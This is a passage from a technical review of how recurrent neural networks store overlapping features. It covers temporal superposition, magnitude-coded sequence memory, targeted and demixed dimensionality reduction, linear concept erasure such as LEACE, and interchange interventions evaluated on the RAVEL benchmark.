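The word length is gone, but the tag vector has also changed from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), which reduces its squared length by 64%. A readout along v now gives 0.36 inside a tag instead of 1. The isolating readout for tag state, (0, 5/3), still gives 1 because it uses only the second unit.

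The reset also breaks the isolating readout for word length, (1, −4/3), which subtracts the interference that the tag state used to cause in the first unit. That interference is gone, so the readout gives a length of −0.8 at the space and 0.2 at the first letter of the next word. The two encoding directions are now orthogonal, but the network's readouts still correct for an overlap of 0.8.

The network could repair the damage by writing 0.8 back into the first unit whenever it resets the length inside a tag. It would have to read the tag state from the previous hidden state and use it to set the candidate value. It could instead subtract the current word length from the first unit without erasing the rest, but it would have to read that length accurately. Neither operation would be necessary if the two features had separate units.

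Orthogonal directions do not avoid the problem if they share neurons. If word length lies along (1, 1)/√2 and tag state along (1, −1)/√2, the forget gates can clear word length only by both closing, which also erases the tag state. In general, if the gates alone clear word length, the tag state survives only in units that carry no word length. A gated network therefore benefits from storing features in separate units when it resets them at different times. This is consistent with the long-range number units that Lakretz and colleagues found, whose gates protected them from the words in between. Nobody appears to have tested whether the need for separate resets causes the separation.

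### Storing what happened and when

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, study how many directions a network needs when it must remember each input for a fixed time. The network receives one number x_t at each step and has to output the number it received k steps earlier. For the first k steps, the correct output is 0. With k = 5, for example, the hidden state must always hold the latest six inputs.

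In most of the experiments, the network had only two neurons. If the recurrence is linear, its hidden state is

h_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_(t−1) + w_2 x_(t−2) + …

where w_0 is the direction in which a new input enters and w_s = W^s w_0 is the direction of an input s steps old. The same input thus has a different encoding direction at each age. The network needs k + 1 of these directions for the task, from w_0 to w_k, and should forget anything older. Sharma and colleagues call it temporal superposition when these directions outnumber the neurons. They use "spatial superposition" for the kind in the previous section.

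#### Two kinds of interference

The output is the dot product of the hidden state with a readout w_y, which should respond only to inputs of age k. Projection interference occurs when an input of another age has a nonzero dot product with w_y. Suppose w_y and w_k are both (1, 0), and an input one step old lies along (0.5, 0.87). If that input has the value 1, it adds 0.5 to the output too early.

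Composition interference occurs when the combined effect of several inputs resembles that of another input. If inputs of two ages lie along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) and both have the value 1, their sum is (1, 0). A single input of age k produces the same hidden state, so no readout can distinguish the two histories.

To calculate the expected error, Sharma and colleagues assume that inputs at different steps are independent. Each input is nonzero with probability p. Let μ be the average of the nonzero values, ν the average of their squares, and a_s the dot product of w_y and w_s. In a linear network, the expected squared error at each step after the first k is the sum of four terms:

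| Term | Formula | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Task error | pν(a_k − 1)² | Rewards reading the input of age k at its correct size |
| Projection interference | pν Σ_(s≠k) a_s² | Penalizes any response to inputs of other ages |
| Mean correction | −2p²μ² Σ_(s≠k) a_s | Rewards positive responses to other ages, which can replace a missing bias |
| Composition interference | p²μ² Σ_(s≠s′) a_s a_s′ | Penalizes responses with the same sign and rewards opposite signs |

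The formula requires ν to be the average square, as the derivation in the paper's appendix defines it, although the main text calls it the variance. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square is 1/3 and the variance is 1/12.

The four terms combine into a simpler expression, which also appears in the appendix:

V [(a_k − 1)² + Σ_(s≠k) a_s²] + M² (Σ_s a_s − 1)²

Here M = pμ and V = pν − p²μ² are the mean and variance of the inputs, including the zeros. The first part is the error in responding to individual inputs. The second is the error in the average output. A network without a bias can reduce this second error by letting inputs of the wrong age contribute. M² is three times V when every input is nonzero, but only about a twelfth of V when 10% are nonzero, so accurate responses to individual inputs matter much more in the latter case.

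#### Spirals in linear networks

Sharma and colleagues trained a linear network on the three-step delay with 10% nonzero inputs, and its measured error closely followed the formula. Training first turned the directions for inputs of all ages towards the readout, then spread them out in order of age. At training step 17,500, the eigenvalues of W were 0.68 ± 0.37i, so each time step rotated an input's direction by 29 degrees and shrank its length to 77%. The input therefore spiralled inward, turning about 86 degrees before the network had to output it.

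The spiral has to shrink. Sharma and colleagues prove that if the largest eigenvalue of W has size 1 or more, the error at each step grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, except for precisely balanced weights that training would not find in practice. An orthogonal matrix keeps old inputs at full strength, so it is unsuitable for this task on long sequences. They also trained networks over a grid of traces and determinants for W, and the best W produced a shrinking spiral for every delay and sparsity they tried.

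#### An interference-free half-space

Next they applied a ReLU to the output, so that an input whose direction points away from the readout causes no projection interference. Half of the space becomes free of interference in this sense. With very sparse inputs, two are seldom active together, so the other interference terms nearly vanish and the error per step is approximately

pν [(ReLU(a_k) − 1)² + Σ_(s≠k) ReLU(a_s)²]

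The best arrangement puts every direction except w_k in the free half. A network with linear recurrence can only approximate this, because W turns an input by the same rule at each step.

The best network for the three-step delay with 10% nonzero inputs rotated each input by about 270 degrees in total and shrank it to 47% of its previous size at each step. In an idealized version that rotates exactly 90 degrees per step, a new input starts perpendicular to the readout, points directly away from it after one step, is perpendicular again after two, and lines up with it after three. None of the first three positions affects the output. The input lines up again four steps later, but by then it has shrunk to about 5% of the correct size.

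Networks that also have a ReLU in the recurrence have more freedom. The best ones placed nearly all the intermediate directions in the free half and kept only w_k outside it. They could also forget an input at once by moving it to a region where both neurons are negative, since the ReLU sets these values to zero at the next step. Sharma and colleagues prove that, for very sparse inputs, each age still has a single encoding direction in such a network, despite the nonlinear recurrence.

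#### From 90 degrees to 270

Whether a network uses the free half depends on how often inputs are nonzero. For a seven-step delay, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU output at each of 200 levels of sparsity, and averaged the best 50. When nonzero inputs were common, the directions from w_0 to w_7 covered about 90 degrees, much as in a linear network. As nonzero inputs became rarer, the angle jumped to about 270 degrees, and the network kept less of its state from step to step.

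Composition interference may make the free half less useful when many inputs are active. A negative contribution is harmless on its own because the ReLU sets it to 0, but it can cancel the correct output when the two are added. For example, if the correct output is 0.5 and another input contributes −0.6, the sum is −0.1 and the ReLU outputs 0.

An angle of 270 degrees is typical, but it varies between networks. In another set of experiments, the best network for a two-step delay with 3% nonzero inputs covered 180 degrees, and the best ones for a five-step delay with 1% or 3% nonzero inputs covered about 230 degrees. One network, for a five-step delay with 30% nonzero inputs, turned through 797 degrees, which is more than two full circles.

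The sparsity at which the change happens also depends on the delay. With 30% nonzero inputs, the best networks for delays of two and three steps had already reached about 270 degrees, while the best one for seven steps was still at 107. This is probably because longer delays keep more inputs active in memory. At that sparsity, a seven-step delay involves 2.4 nonzero inputs on average, and a two-step delay involves 0.9.

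These arrangements describe the best networks rather than a typical training run. In sets of 1,000 networks, 11% to 31% of the linear ones met the criteria for the expected geometry, as did 21% to 54% of those with a ReLU output and 8% to 31% of those with a ReLU in both the output and the recurrence. The criteria were rough. For networks with a ReLU output, they required each step to keep more than half of an input, which would exclude several of the best networks for short delays.

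Sharma and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger networks. They trained 1,000 networks with 100 neurons to recall 75 features after two steps, which requires 225 directions. In all of them, inputs of the wrong age produced a negative response on average, so the ReLU could remove much of it. The networks with the lowest error also responded positively to inputs of the correct age. Some networks did not, possibly because the ReLU blocked the training signal. This failure disappeared with a version of the ReLU that lets part of a negative value through.

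#### Dropping whole features

A network that has to remember several features for several steps may drop some of them entirely. In one experiment, networks with two neurons and ReLU recurrence had to recall five features of nearly equal importance (their weights in the error ranged from 1 down to about 0.89). With no delay, the best network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The best network stored three features with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with a delay of three or more.

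Sharma and colleagues call this strategy all-or-none. A network gains nothing by storing a feature for four steps if the task requires it after five. Recalling three features after one step takes six directions, as does recalling two features after two steps or a single feature after five.

#### How far the results apply to text

Text breaks several of the assumptions. Characters depend on their neighbours, and although any given letter is rare, some character arrives at every step. A network that remembers recent characters therefore always has several inputs active together, which is when composition interference matters. Shi and colleagues also point out that delayed recall only preserves past values without computing new features from them, whereas a word-length counter has to add to its value at every letter.

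The fixed delay also affects how the network arranges its features. In text, a network needs the current word length and tag state at each character, and a tag closes after an unpredictable number of characters. Sharma and colleagues tried a version of the task with random delays of up to ten steps, in which a cue marked when to start repeating the sequence. The directions for successive ages then often lay along a shrinking line instead of a spiral, and networks with up to seven input features typically used only two or three main directions. The researchers consider these results preliminary because two neurons are too few to solve the task perfectly.

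Even so, temporal superposition makes a shortage of dimensions more plausible than the number of named features suggests. Suppose a network with 128 units has to remember which of 50 characters occurred at each of the last ten positions. That gives 500 combinations of character and age, not counting word length or tag state. A real network may keep much less, but an estimate of its memory load has to include the recent past as well as the features of the current character.

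### Networks that store items by age

Studies of working memory have looked for age-dependent directions in larger networks. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained simple recurrent networks with 512 units, and GRUs and LSTMs with 256, on sequences of six object images. For each image, the network had to judge whether the object's location, identity or category matched that of the object one, two or three images earlier. An existing image-recognition network supplied the inputs.

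Lei and colleagues compared three possible arrangements. In the first, each place in the sequence has its own fixed subspace. In the second, every new object enters the same subspace and then moves through others over time. In the third, each object has its own entry subspace and its own path.

Decoders fitted to the hidden state when an object appeared were much less accurate on later states, although the network still remembered the object. The network therefore did not keep objects in fixed slots. In networks trained to compare several properties, accuracy partly recovered when the network had to use the stored object, as if the memory had moved back towards its original form.

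Decoders fitted to one object when it appeared worked almost as well on later objects when they appeared. New objects therefore entered a shared subspace, and the network had to move older ones to make room. A rotation described each move well. Lei and colleagues could swap the rotations of two objects of the same age with little loss of accuracy, but not the rotations of one object at two different ages. They conclude that the networks store objects by age.

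The same results suggest that the rotation changes with time, whereas a linear network applies the same matrix W at every step. I would give this less weight because a rotation fitted to a few decoders is well determined only within the subspace they span. A rotation fitted at an early age might therefore fail later even if the network always applied the same matrix.

Lei and colleagues note that the subspaces that store objects by age use the same units and may overlap, which could explain why each memory becomes less reliable as the network remembers more items. The directions for different property values were also slightly less orthogonal in the hidden state than in the image-recognition network. Lei and colleagues did not test whether larger networks would also store objects by age.

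*Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) reports a cleaner separation in a network that had to remember the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. The network stored the two orientations in orthogonal subspaces. Its connections appeared to move the first orientation to a different subspace as the second arrived, so that the second, which came through the same input channel, did not overwrite it.

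*Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (Bi and Zhou, 2019) describes a case closer to a counter combined with a switch. The networks had to track elapsed time together with other information, such as a location, and they stored the two in orthogonal subspaces. As time passed, the hidden state followed nearly parallel paths for different values of the other information, which helped a decoder for elapsed time work across those values. If a text network did the same, its state would move along parallel paths inside and outside tags as a word got longer. Unlike elapsed time, however, word length returns to zero at each boundary.

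The geometry of a memory can also change when the network retrieves it. Pellegrino and Chadwick found that a network trained to remember several items kept its state on a torus-shaped surface, with a separate loop for each item. The surface stretched and bent as the network retrieved different items. The cosine between two features may therefore differ between when the network is storing them and when it retrieves one.

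### Positions stored by magnitude

Some small networks distinguish items by the size of their vectors rather than by direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read a sequence of one to nine random symbols and then repeat it. The training set contained a million sequences made from 30 possible symbols. While repeating a sequence, the network received each of its outputs as its next input.

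A network could give each combination of symbol and position its own direction, but this would require 270 directions. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by swapping parts of the hidden state between two sequences. They trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. If a group of dimensions held the third symbol, copying their values from another sequence should change only the third symbol of the output. In a second version, they looked for dimensions that held pairs of neighbouring symbols.

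The table gives the average over five training runs, in percent. For the three edits, it shows how often the network produced the whole intended sequence.

| Hidden units | Repeats the sequence correctly | Exchange of single positions | Exchange of neighbouring pairs | Magnitude edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
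| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The largest networks had a separate subspace for each position, and those with 256 units had subspaces for neighbouring pairs. In the smallest networks, neither exchange worked, even though these networks repeated nearly all sequences correctly.

The way the gates closed suggested an explanation. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which froze one group of units after another. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer before it can read the next.

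#### An example with two items

They also built a toy model in which each symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. With two symbols, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the hidden state after two items is

h = first + 0.4 × second

The four possible sequences give these states:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| a a | (1.4, 0) |
| a b | (1, 0.4) |
| b a | (0.4, 1) |
| b b | (0, 1.4) |

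To decode (1, 0.4), the network outputs the symbol with the larger value, which is a. It then receives a as input and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0, 0.4), so the next output is b. The factor has to be below 0.5 for this to work with sequences of any length. At 0.4, all later symbols together add at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first.

A linear probe can identify the first symbol by checking which neuron has the larger value, but it cannot identify the second. All four states lie on one line, and the second symbol alternates between a and b along it, so no single boundary separates the two. The probe would get the second symbol right for at most three of the four sequences, even though the state contains it without any loss.

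Trained networks showed the same pattern. In networks with 64 units, a linear probe that decoded the whole sequence at once was right 1% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer was right 4% of the time. A probe that decoded one symbol, subtracted it at the appropriate scale and then decoded the next was right 97% of the time.

The layered encoding depended on feeding the network's outputs back in as inputs. When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of the same size without this feedback, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 89% of the time, and exchanging neighbouring pairs worked in 95% of cases. These networks could not use their own outputs to remove one layer at a time, so they learned separate subspaces, despite having only 64 units.

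#### How strong the evidence is

To edit the small networks, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector e for each symbol and a set of scales s_j for each position j:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

The symbol ⊙ means that each unit has its own scale. The scales could decay exponentially with position and change linearly. With the decay and the linear change fixed, accuracy in the 64-unit networks was 21%, compared with 87% for the full edit.

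Each unit has its own scale, so some can decay faster than others, and a symbol's direction may then differ somewhat between positions. The magnitude edit also worked in the largest networks, where each position had its own subspace, so its success alone does not prove that all positions share one direction. The evidence for magnitude codes in the small networks is stronger because the exchanges and one-shot probes failed there and the gates closed gradually and together.

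#### What a cosine misses

In the two-item example, replacing a with b at the first position moves the hidden state by (−1, 1), and doing so at the second position moves it by (−0.4, 0.4). The cosine between these directions is 1, as it was for two features on one line, so no isolating readout exists. The network can still recover both items perfectly, so it would be wrong to conclude from the cosine that it cannot keep the two positions apart.

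Only the lengths of the two vectors, 1.41 and 0.57, distinguish the positions. The cosine ignores length, and scaling each vector to length 1 before comparing them, as researchers often do, removes the difference. Principal angles would not help either, since both positions use the same subspace.

The size of an edit matters for the same reason. Starting from the state for "a a", adding (−0.4, 0.4) changes the second symbol, and adding (−1, 1) changes the first. Adding (−0.7, 0.7) gives (0.7, 0.7), which does not correspond to any sequence. A researcher who tries edits of several sizes along one direction might therefore change a different item with each one.

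A magnitude code seems a poor fit for word length and tag state, because the network needs both features at every character but can easily read only the largest layer. Csordás and colleagues say that such codes suit sequences that a network retrieves in order or in reverse, and that it is unclear whether they are useful in more complex tasks. Nested markup requires retrieval in reverse order, since after `<p><em>` the network has to close "em" before "p". It could therefore store the names of open elements at different scales, with the most recent largest. The encoding directions for the inner and outer names might then have a cosine near 1 even in a network that always closes its tags correctly.

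## Separating two named features in a trained network

Once every character has a label for both word length and tag state, a researcher can try to separate the two features without retraining the network. The researcher may want to read one feature without the other, delete it, or replace its value with one from another text. These tasks are easy when the encoding directions are orthogonal. The examples below again use the overlapping pair, with u = (1, 0) for word length, v = (0.8, 0.6) for tag state and a cosine of 0.8. In them, half of all characters are inside tags, and word length has a variance of 4.

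### Joint regression

Joint regression, described earlier, estimates u and v even when the labels are correlated. The estimates are correct on average if the hidden state is a sum of the labelled features plus unrelated noise. The researcher then converts these estimates into isolating readouts.

The conversion is more sensitive to errors in the estimated directions when overlap is high. Suppose the estimated tag direction is 3 degrees too close to the word-length direction. At a cosine of 0.8, the true directions are 37 degrees apart, and the length readout is 0.09 letters too low for words inside tags. At a cosine of 0.99, the directions are only 8 degrees apart, and the same 3-degree error makes the readout 0.59 letters too low. Reading along u with no correction would make it 0.99 letters too high, so the correction reduces the size of the readout error by only about 40%.

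### Targeted dimensionality reduction

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, extended regression into a method called targeted dimensionality reduction. They trained two monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and, depending on a cue, report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. They made 1,402 recordings from single neurons and small groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The typical neuron responded to several task variables at once.

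The method has three steps:

1. Average the responses for each combination of conditions and keep only the first 12 principal components, to reduce noise.
2. Regress each neuron's activity on the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context, which gives one direction per variable.
3. Make the four directions orthogonal and project the activity onto them.

Orthogonal axes do not guarantee separate readings. The usual way to make directions orthogonal is to keep one as it is and remove from each later one whatever lies along those before it. The running pair shows why the order matters:

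| Direction kept as it is | Reading on the length axis | Reading on the tag axis |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | L + 0.8T | 0.6T |
| Tag state | 0.6L | 0.8L + T |

Only the last axis isolates its feature, because it is orthogonal to the other feature's encoding direction, but it also captures less of that feature. The tag axis in the top row captures 36% of the variance that tag state causes, and it would capture 2% if the cosine between the two encoding directions were 0.99.

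In monkey F, one of two monkeys studied by Mante and colleagues, the regression directions for colour and choice were strongly correlated, so the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance. Noise is unlikely to explain the correlation, since axes fitted to separate halves of the trials agreed closely. The study tested whether the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues could reject this idea for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A, but could neither accept nor reject it for colour in monkey F.

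The method needs only activity and labels, so it works just as well on the hidden states of artificial networks. Mante and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on a version of the task, and it reproduced the main features of the recordings. As in the monkeys, the network received both kinds of evidence at full strength and selected the relevant kind internally.

The method is also limited to a single fixed axis for each variable. Mante and colleagues checked this by refitting the axes for motion, colour and context at each moment while the dots were visible, and the refitted axes explained about as much variance as the fixed ones. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, later used a new method and found that each variable was encoded in several dimensions and that the code changed over time, with steady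 accumulation followed by rotation. In a text network, a single length axis would likewise miss a count encoded along a curve, and a single tag axis would miss a tag direction that changes after the opening bracket.

### Demixed principal component analysis

Targeted dimensionality reduction uses one axis both to read a feature and to describe how the feature changes the activity. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes demixed PCA, which uses a separate axis for each. The method first splits the recorded activity X into parts. In the running example, one part replaces each hidden state with the average for its word length, and another replaces it with the average for its tag state. An interaction part holds whatever else is in the averages for each combination of word length and tag state, and the remainder is noise.

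For the word-length part X_L, the method then finds the matrices D and F that minimize

‖X_L − F D X‖²

D compresses the full hidden states into a few numbers, and F rebuilds the length averages from them. The rows of D are therefore readout directions, and the columns of F are encoding directions. This calculation has an exact solution. It is repeated separately for the other parts, so axes for different features may overlap.

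With balanced data and no noise, demixed PCA would recover both kinds of direction for the running pair. F would point along u, and D along the isolating readout (1, −4/3). Noise changes D because the method minimizes the total error. If each neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, D becomes the compromise readout (0.96, −0.64) from earlier, which still makes words inside tags look 0.38 letters longer. At a cosine of 0.99, this interference rises to 0.87 letters, close to the 0.99 letters from reading along u. When overlap is high, demixed PCA leaves most of the mixing in place because removing it would increase the total error.

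The exact split into parts needs equal amounts of data for every combination of features. Researchers can rebalance unequal samples, but only if every combination occurs. In one dataset that Kobak and colleagues analysed, rats classified mixtures of two odours and made almost no mistakes on the pure odours. Kobak and colleagues had to leave the pure odours out of the calculation because there were too few errors to compare. Researchers would have to make a similar exclusion if their text had no long words inside tags.

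The interaction part can also reflect an unlabelled feature. In another dataset, monkeys saw two squares in succession and judged whether their locations matched. Demixed PCA found strong interactions between the first square's location and the decision, but these encoded the second square's location, which follows from the first location and the decision. An apparent interaction between word length and tag state could similarly come from position within a tag.

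Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats. It explained almost as much variance as ordinary principal components while largely separating the task variables. Most encoding axes for different variables were nearly orthogonal, though the method did not require this, and 38 of 277 pairs (14%) were clearly not orthogonal. The recordings were therefore a mild test and provide little evidence of how well the method works when two axes have a cosine of 0.8.

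### Erasing one feature

Linear concept erasure changes the hidden state so that a linear probe can no longer find a chosen feature. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier for the feature and removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the classifier's weight vector. It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats until the classifiers do no better than chance.

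The method removes readout directions, so it removes too much when features overlap. For the running pair without noise, the best tag classifier reads along (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves (L + 0.8T, 0), which still depends on tag state. If word lengths follow a bell curve, a threshold on the first neuron identifies the tag state about 58% of the time. The next round therefore removes the first neuron as well, and word length with it. A larger network would have other dimensions left, but the method would still remove more than the tag feature requires.

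Projecting out the encoding direction v removes the tag state in one step. It also removes the part of word length that lies along v:

u − 0.8v = (0.36, −0.48)

This vector has a length of 0.6, so the word-length direction keeps 0.6 of its original length. If the network's readout for length is along u, it now gives 3.6 for a ten-letter word. The isolating readout (1, −4/3) still gives 10 because it is orthogonal to v. In general, when two directions have a cosine of c, projecting out one leaves the other with √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 0.14 when c is 0.99.

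LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids most of this damage by using one direction to measure the feature and another to remove it:

h′ = h − s (r · (h − h̄))

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, and s is the covariance of the hidden state with the tag state. The readout r points along Σ_h⁻¹s, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the hidden state, and is scaled so that r · s = 1. After the edit, the hidden state and the tag state have zero covariance, so a linear probe for the tag state trained with a standard loss can do no better than one that ignores the hidden state. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change.

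The table compares the methods on the running pair, without noise and with uncorrelated labels. It leaves out constants.

| Edit | Hidden state afterwards | Size of the length direction |
|---|---|---|
| One round of nullspace projection | (L + 0.8T, 0) | 1 |
| Two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Projecting out v | (0.36L, −0.48L) | 0.6 |
| LEACE | (L, 0) | 1 |

At a noise level of 0.3, LEACE leaves the length direction at 0.96 of its size. At the same noise level and a cosine of 0.99, it leaves 0.49, because a tag readout that excludes word length would now pick up too much noise. If both features lie on one line, LEACE deletes both.

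#### When the labels are correlated

Erasing one of two correlated features also changes the other, even if their encoding directions are orthogonal. Suppose words have an average length of 2 inside tags and 4 outside, as in the earlier example. If the hidden state kept accurate word lengths, a linear probe could use them to predict the tag state. To prevent this, any linear eraser has to make the encoded average lengths equal or remove length from the hidden state.

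LEACE makes the average hidden state the same inside and outside tags. In the noiseless case, it removes the tag vector, adds one letter to the encoded length inside tags and subtracts one outside, so that the average encoded length is 3 in both places. A three-letter word is then encoded as 4 letters long inside a tag and 2 outside. If word length has a total variance of 4, the erasure removes a quarter of that variance.

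Fitting the eraser to a sample with the same word lengths inside and outside tags prevents this shift, because s then points along v alone. But a probe could still predict the tag state from word length in ordinary text. The balanced sample is therefore better for deleting the network's tag signal to see what changes, while an unbalanced sample is better for stopping later computations from using anything linearly related to tags.

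An eraser for a recurrent network also has to match the time since the feature entered the hidden state, because the feature's direction can change at each step. With the earlier matrix diag(1, 0.5), projecting out the bracket's original direction one character later would leave 28% of the tag vector's length.

### Swapping components between inputs

Regression and demixed PCA find directions that correlate with a feature, but the network may not use them. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* makes this criticism of targeted methods and adds that they leave out the recurrent interactions that solve the task. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring the resulting behaviour.

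Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, builds the intervention into the search. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input that differ in the feature of interest. The method then replaces one component of the base state with the matching component of the source state:

h′ = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

The rows of W are k orthogonal vectors of length 1. At first they are arbitrary, so the swap produces the wrong output. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only W, until the edited network gives the correct output for the source's value of the feature.

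The original training objective measures only whether the target feature changes, so the swap might also transfer other features. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) added a second objective that penalizes any change in the other features, and called the result multi-task distributed alignment search.

#### Why an orthogonal swap can fail

The swapped component is an orthogonal projection, so the swap cannot separate overlapping features if the network reads them with isolating readouts. Suppose the base state is (3, 0), from the third letter of a word outside a tag, and the source state is (6.8, 0.6), from the sixth letter of a word inside a tag. A clean swap would turn the tag feature on and keep the length at 3.

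| Component swapped | New hidden state | Tag state | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along v | (5.72, 2.04) | 3.4 | 3 |
| Along (0, 1) | (3, 0.6) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Measured with (0, 5/3), added along v | (3.8, 0.6) | 1 | 3 |

Swapping along v makes the tag signal more than three times too strong, because it includes part of the difference in word length. Swapping along (0, 1) gets the tag state right but makes the word look 0.8 letters shorter. Directions between these two reduce one error but increase the other. The edit in the last row avoids both errors. Like LEACE, it measures the tag difference with an isolating readout and adds it along the encoding direction. No rotation can produce this edit unless u and v are orthogonal.

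If the two texts were matched for word length, the swap along v would transfer exactly one unit of tag state, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the swap isolates that feature. Tests of isolation therefore need pairs of texts that differ in both features.

#### The RAVEL benchmark

RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. For example, one test replaces part of the internal state for "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". If the method has found the continent feature, the model should now output "Asia". With the same edit, it should still output "French" when prompted for the language people speak in Paris.

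The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of tests in which another attribute keeps its original value, and the overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues applied the benchmark to Llama2-7B, a 32-layer transformer, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They edited the model's activations at the last token of each entity's name.

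Averaged over the five types, multi-task alignment search scored highest, with 60.1% on entities absent from its training data and 65.6% on new prompts. The original version of the search scored 56.5% and 57.3%. A linear erasure method looks for the subspace whose removal most hurts the best linear classifier, then swaps this subspace between inputs. It scored 48.8% and 50.9%.

These averages need a baseline. An edit that does nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score of about 95%, since the model answers about 95% of the selected prompts correctly. Its overall score would be close to 50%. The separate scores for unseen entities, in percent, are more informative:

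| Entities | Method | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Erasure subspace | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Cities | Alignment search | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Cities | Multi-task version | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Verbs | Erasure subspace | 65.0 | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Verbs | Alignment search | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Verbs | Multi-task version | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |

For cities, the multi-task version controlled the target attribute somewhat less well but isolated it much better. For verbs, it preserved the other attributes mostly because it changed very little, with a cause score of only 1.2% for the past tense.

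Swapping more dimensions involved the same trade-off, generally raising the cause score and lowering the isolation score. Isolation also varied by layer. For a city's country, it rose in the multi-task version from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, so a feature that looks entangled at one layer may be separable at another.

Some pairs of attributes, such as latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with every method. Editing a city's country also changed its language, whereas language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with all five methods that used labels, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. However, all five methods swap orthogonal components, so they would share the weakness in the two-neuron example. Country and language also depend on each other in the world, and a model that updates one after a change in the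 other may be reasoning correctly. Word length and tag state have no such logical link, so they are a cleaner test.

The RAVEL results come from a transformer, which doesn't have to carry its memory forward in one vector. The closest evidence from recurrent networks comes from Csordás and colleagues, whose position swaps succeeded in wide GRUs and failed in narrow ones that stored positions by magnitude. Their score also tested isolation, since a swap counted as a failure if it damaged any other position.

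### Editing a recurrent state

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to correct a recurrent network as it processed text. Like Lakretz and colleagues, they tested subject-verb agreement in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units.

They first trained a separate probe for grammatical number at each word position and tested each probe at all the other positions. The sentences had five words between subject and verb, with a noun of the opposite number three words after the subject. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere, while those trained on the words in between worked well at each other's positions. The network seemed to store number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. In sentences where the network later predicted the wrong verb form, probe accuracy was already lower at the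 subject, before the second noun.

Giulianelli and colleagues therefore edited the state at the subject. They paused the network there, applied probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and computed how each probe's error would change with each unit's activity. They then moved the activities a small step in the direction that reduced the error and let the network continue. The procedure tests whether the network relies on the representation, but it cannot serve as a practical repair because it uses the correct answer.

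Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on versions in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. The improvement on the original sentences is less certain than it looks, because the test set has only 41 of them and the increase is three more correct answers. On the 369 altered sentences, the increase is 18.

The edit seemed to have few side effects. One test sentence began "An official estimate issued in 2003", and the network originally gave "suggest" a slightly better score than "suggests". The edit put "suggests" clearly ahead, and the scores of the words in between moved by less than 0.03. Giulianelli and colleagues also found that the edit made no strong difference to how well the network predicted a small set of sentences. Measuring overall prediction is a weaker test than RAVEL's isolation score, because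 an average over all words could hide damage to a feature that matters only occasionally.

Their editing method could cause such damage when features overlap. A linear probe's error changes fastest along the probe's weights, so the edit moves the hidden state along a readout direction. In the running example, such an edit turns the tag state on but, as shown earlier, also reduces the word length read by a network that uses the isolating readout.

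#### Following an edit over later steps

Testing an edit to a recurrent network's hidden state requires following it for several steps, because the network keeps transforming the edited state. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two neurons, and the recurrence rotates the two-neuron state by 90 degrees at each step. Adding 1 to the second neuron leaves the current output unchanged, but the next step carries the change into the first neuron at full size. A test that stopped after one step would miss this effect.

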